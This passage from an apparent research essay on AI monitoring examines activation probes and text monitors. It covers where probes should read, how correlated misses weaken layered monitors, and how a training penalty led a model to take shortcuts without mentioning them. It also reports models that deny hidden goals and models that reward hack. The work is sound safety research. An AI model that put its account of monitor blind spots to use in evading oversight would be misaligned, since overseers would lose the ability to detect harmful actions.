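Reading many tokens made little difference on most of the larger models, where all four designs scored within 5 percentage points of one another. The exception was Kimi K3, where both designs that read many tokens scored 98 per cent and the two that read one token scored 89 and 94 per cent. The designs that read many tokens were also better at detecting when a hint had made a model give an answer it did not believe.

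The added question probably explains why one token was often enough, since it leads the model to gather the relevant information at the end of the text, as a question about a story does. An overseer may therefore be able to create a collection point instead of searching for one. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* applied the same idea to a model trained to write insecure code in response to certain prompts. The difference between middle-layer activations for "yes" and "no" answers to "Are you doing something dangerous?" separated those prompts almost perfectly from harmless ones.

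The method's drawbacks are that the model has to process the extra question after every action and that the question's wording can affect the results. Changing the question moved a probe's score by up to 33 percentage points on a model with 2 billion parameters, but by no more than 6 points on related models with at least 9 billion.

### Readable where the model does not use it

A probe's high accuracy at a site shows that the site carries information about a property, but not that the model uses the information there. The rhyme at the newline in Llama-3.1-70B is an example. Bajwa and Poesio likewise found that in Llama-3.1-8B the best layer for steering can be well before the best layer for detection. Steering early leaves later layers to process the change, while a probe that reads late can draw on more of the model's computation.

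A bottleneck can be uninformative, as the super weight in Llama-7B is. Shafran and Geva's causal probes were slightly less accurate at detection than ordinary probes.

A probe can rely on a copy of the information that the model doesn't use, as long as the copy stays there. But further training may remove that copy, and the model could then still carry out the harmful behaviour without the probe detecting it. The case for probing a bottleneck is that the behaviour needs the information to pass through that site, so the information must be there whenever the behaviour occurs, although it may have taken a form that the probe can't read.

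Even a well-placed probe can only read what the current forward pass represents. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to promote a fictional company to enterprise customers and to deny doing so. The model did not pursue this goal with free users. Their probe caught 94 per cent of the false denials to enterprise customers, but only 2 per cent of the same denials to free users. They suggest that the model in some sense doesn't believe it has the goal when talking to free users. An auditor who tested only the free version would therefore probably miss the goal.

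An experiment could test directly whether bottlenecks make better monitoring sites:

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the request is harmful, and patch each position and layer to measure how much the model's behaviour depends on it. Exclude the last position in the late layers, which the architecture guarantees will matter.
2. Train the same kind of probe at every site and measure its accuracy on validation data.
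3. Compare the sites with the largest patching effects, the sites with the highest accuracy and a random selection, using the same number of sites and the same training data for each group. Add a probe that reads every token at one layer as a reference.
4. Set every threshold to give 1 per cent false alarms, then count misses on familiar prompts, on longer prompts and new tasks, and after further training of the model.

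If bottlenecks are better, the sites chosen by patching should lose less accuracy in the last two conditions, even if they start slightly less accurate. If the sites chosen by accuracy lose equally little, patching does not help in choosing sites. Sites that the two methods rank differently, such as Llama's newline, are the most informative. The experiment would need about 1,350 harmful cases for each group of sites to distinguish a 10 per cent miss rate from a 7 per cent one with 80 per cent power, or usually fewer if every probe reads the same cases.

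### Two monitors with the same blind spot

A monitor can also fail, so it belongs in its own fault tree, where the top event is a harmful action going unflagged. If two monitors check every action and either can raise the alarm, the top event occurs only when both miss the action, so an AND gate joins their misses. If each monitor misses 10 per cent of harmful actions and their misses are independent, both miss 1 per cent.

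Now suppose that 30 per cent of each monitor's misses have a shared cause. This cause accounts for 3 per cent of all cases and defeats both monitors together. Each monitor also misses about 7 per cent of cases for reasons of its own, so the joint miss rate is approximately

0.03 + 0.07² = 0.0349

This is about three and a half times the rate for independent monitors. More generally, if each monitor has a miss rate m and a share β of its misses comes from the common cause, the joint miss rate is about βm + ((1 − β)m)². The table applies this formula, and its equivalent for three monitors, to a miss rate of 10 per cent:

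| Share of misses with a common cause | Missed by both of two monitors | Missed by all of three monitors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 5.0% |

If a common cause accounts for 30 per cent of each monitor's misses, adding a third monitor helps little. Halving that share, while keeping each monitor's total miss rate the same, would lower the rate at which two monitors both miss from 3.5 to 2.2 per cent.

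Published results give only indirect evidence of how often probes and text monitors miss the same attacks. Kramár and colleagues' windowed probe and Flash both did worse on conversations that turn harmful gradually than on short or very long attacks. In an equal mix of the three kinds, the probe would miss 12.6 per cent and Flash 9.4 per cent. Both would miss 1.2 per cent if all their misses were independent, or 1.5 per cent if the misses were independent only within each kind of attack. Any tendency to miss the same attacks within a kind would raise the joint rate further. Alfano and colleagues found that both their probes and their text monitors became less accurate later in long sessions, though the content of those sessions may differ in other ways.

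Labels are another possible common cause. If the language model that labels the training data fails to recognise a kind of harm, the probe may learn the same mistake, and a test set with labels from the same source will not reveal it. The probe on Beam did not copy every mistake. It flagged 21 per cent of the chunks labelled harmless in harmful sessions, and many of these appeared harmful when Alfano and colleagues inspected them by hand.

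Monitors can also share a blind spot with the model they watch. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested Chinese models that give false answers to politically sensitive questions, and assumed that a text monitor from a similar developer would not flag those answers. On all but the smallest model, every probe design ranked a false answer above a truthful one at least 98 per cent of the time. A probe and a text monitor may therefore fail for different reasons more often than two text monitors do.

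A developer can measure the overlap directly by running both monitors on the same harmful cases and counting those that both miss. With 1,000 cases and 10 per cent miss rates, both monitors should miss about 10 of the same cases if their misses are independent, and about 35 if 30 per cent of each monitor's misses have a common cause.

A cascade doesn't offer the same protection as two monitors that both check everything. It misses a harmful prompt if

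(the probe is confident that the prompt is harmless) ∨ (the probe is uncertain ∧ the language model misses it)

A confident mistake by the probe is a single point of failure (a minimal cut set of order one), because the second monitor never receives the prompt. Sending the second monitor a random sample of the prompts the probe has cleared would show how often these mistakes occur, but it would not remove the single point of failure.

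Monitors can also fail by not running. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes software for running probes on live models. The operator can choose whether the software lets the model continue unchecked or stops the response when a probe takes too long. If a probe runs in the background and its queue fills up, the software discards the oldest activations by default, so the probe may never read the harmful ones. The software counts the discarded activations. Without that count, an operator might not know that the monitor had failed.

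### Penalising what the monitor reads

Training a model can disable a monitor without changing the monitor itself. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. During the run, open discussion of shortcuts in that reasoning fell by 61 per cent, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

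*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more detail from the company's safety report. The run was small and not part of any production model. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 per cent, so an overseer who counted only mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. If those signs track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the penalty did not act on the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions.

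Written reasoning is a bottleneck only for computations too long for the model to finish between one sampled token and the next, and a shortcut may not need one that long. The penalty therefore removed the evidence from the text without removing the behaviour. Google cites this result as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

An activation probe provides a second way to monitor a model, one that doesn't depend on the model's choice of words. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that detect it. But a probe may misread the activations that result when people reword their requests or when training rewards the model for low probe scores. Developers who want to keep a probe as a monitor therefore have reason to leave its score out of the training objective and to retest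 it on independently labelled cases after each round of training.
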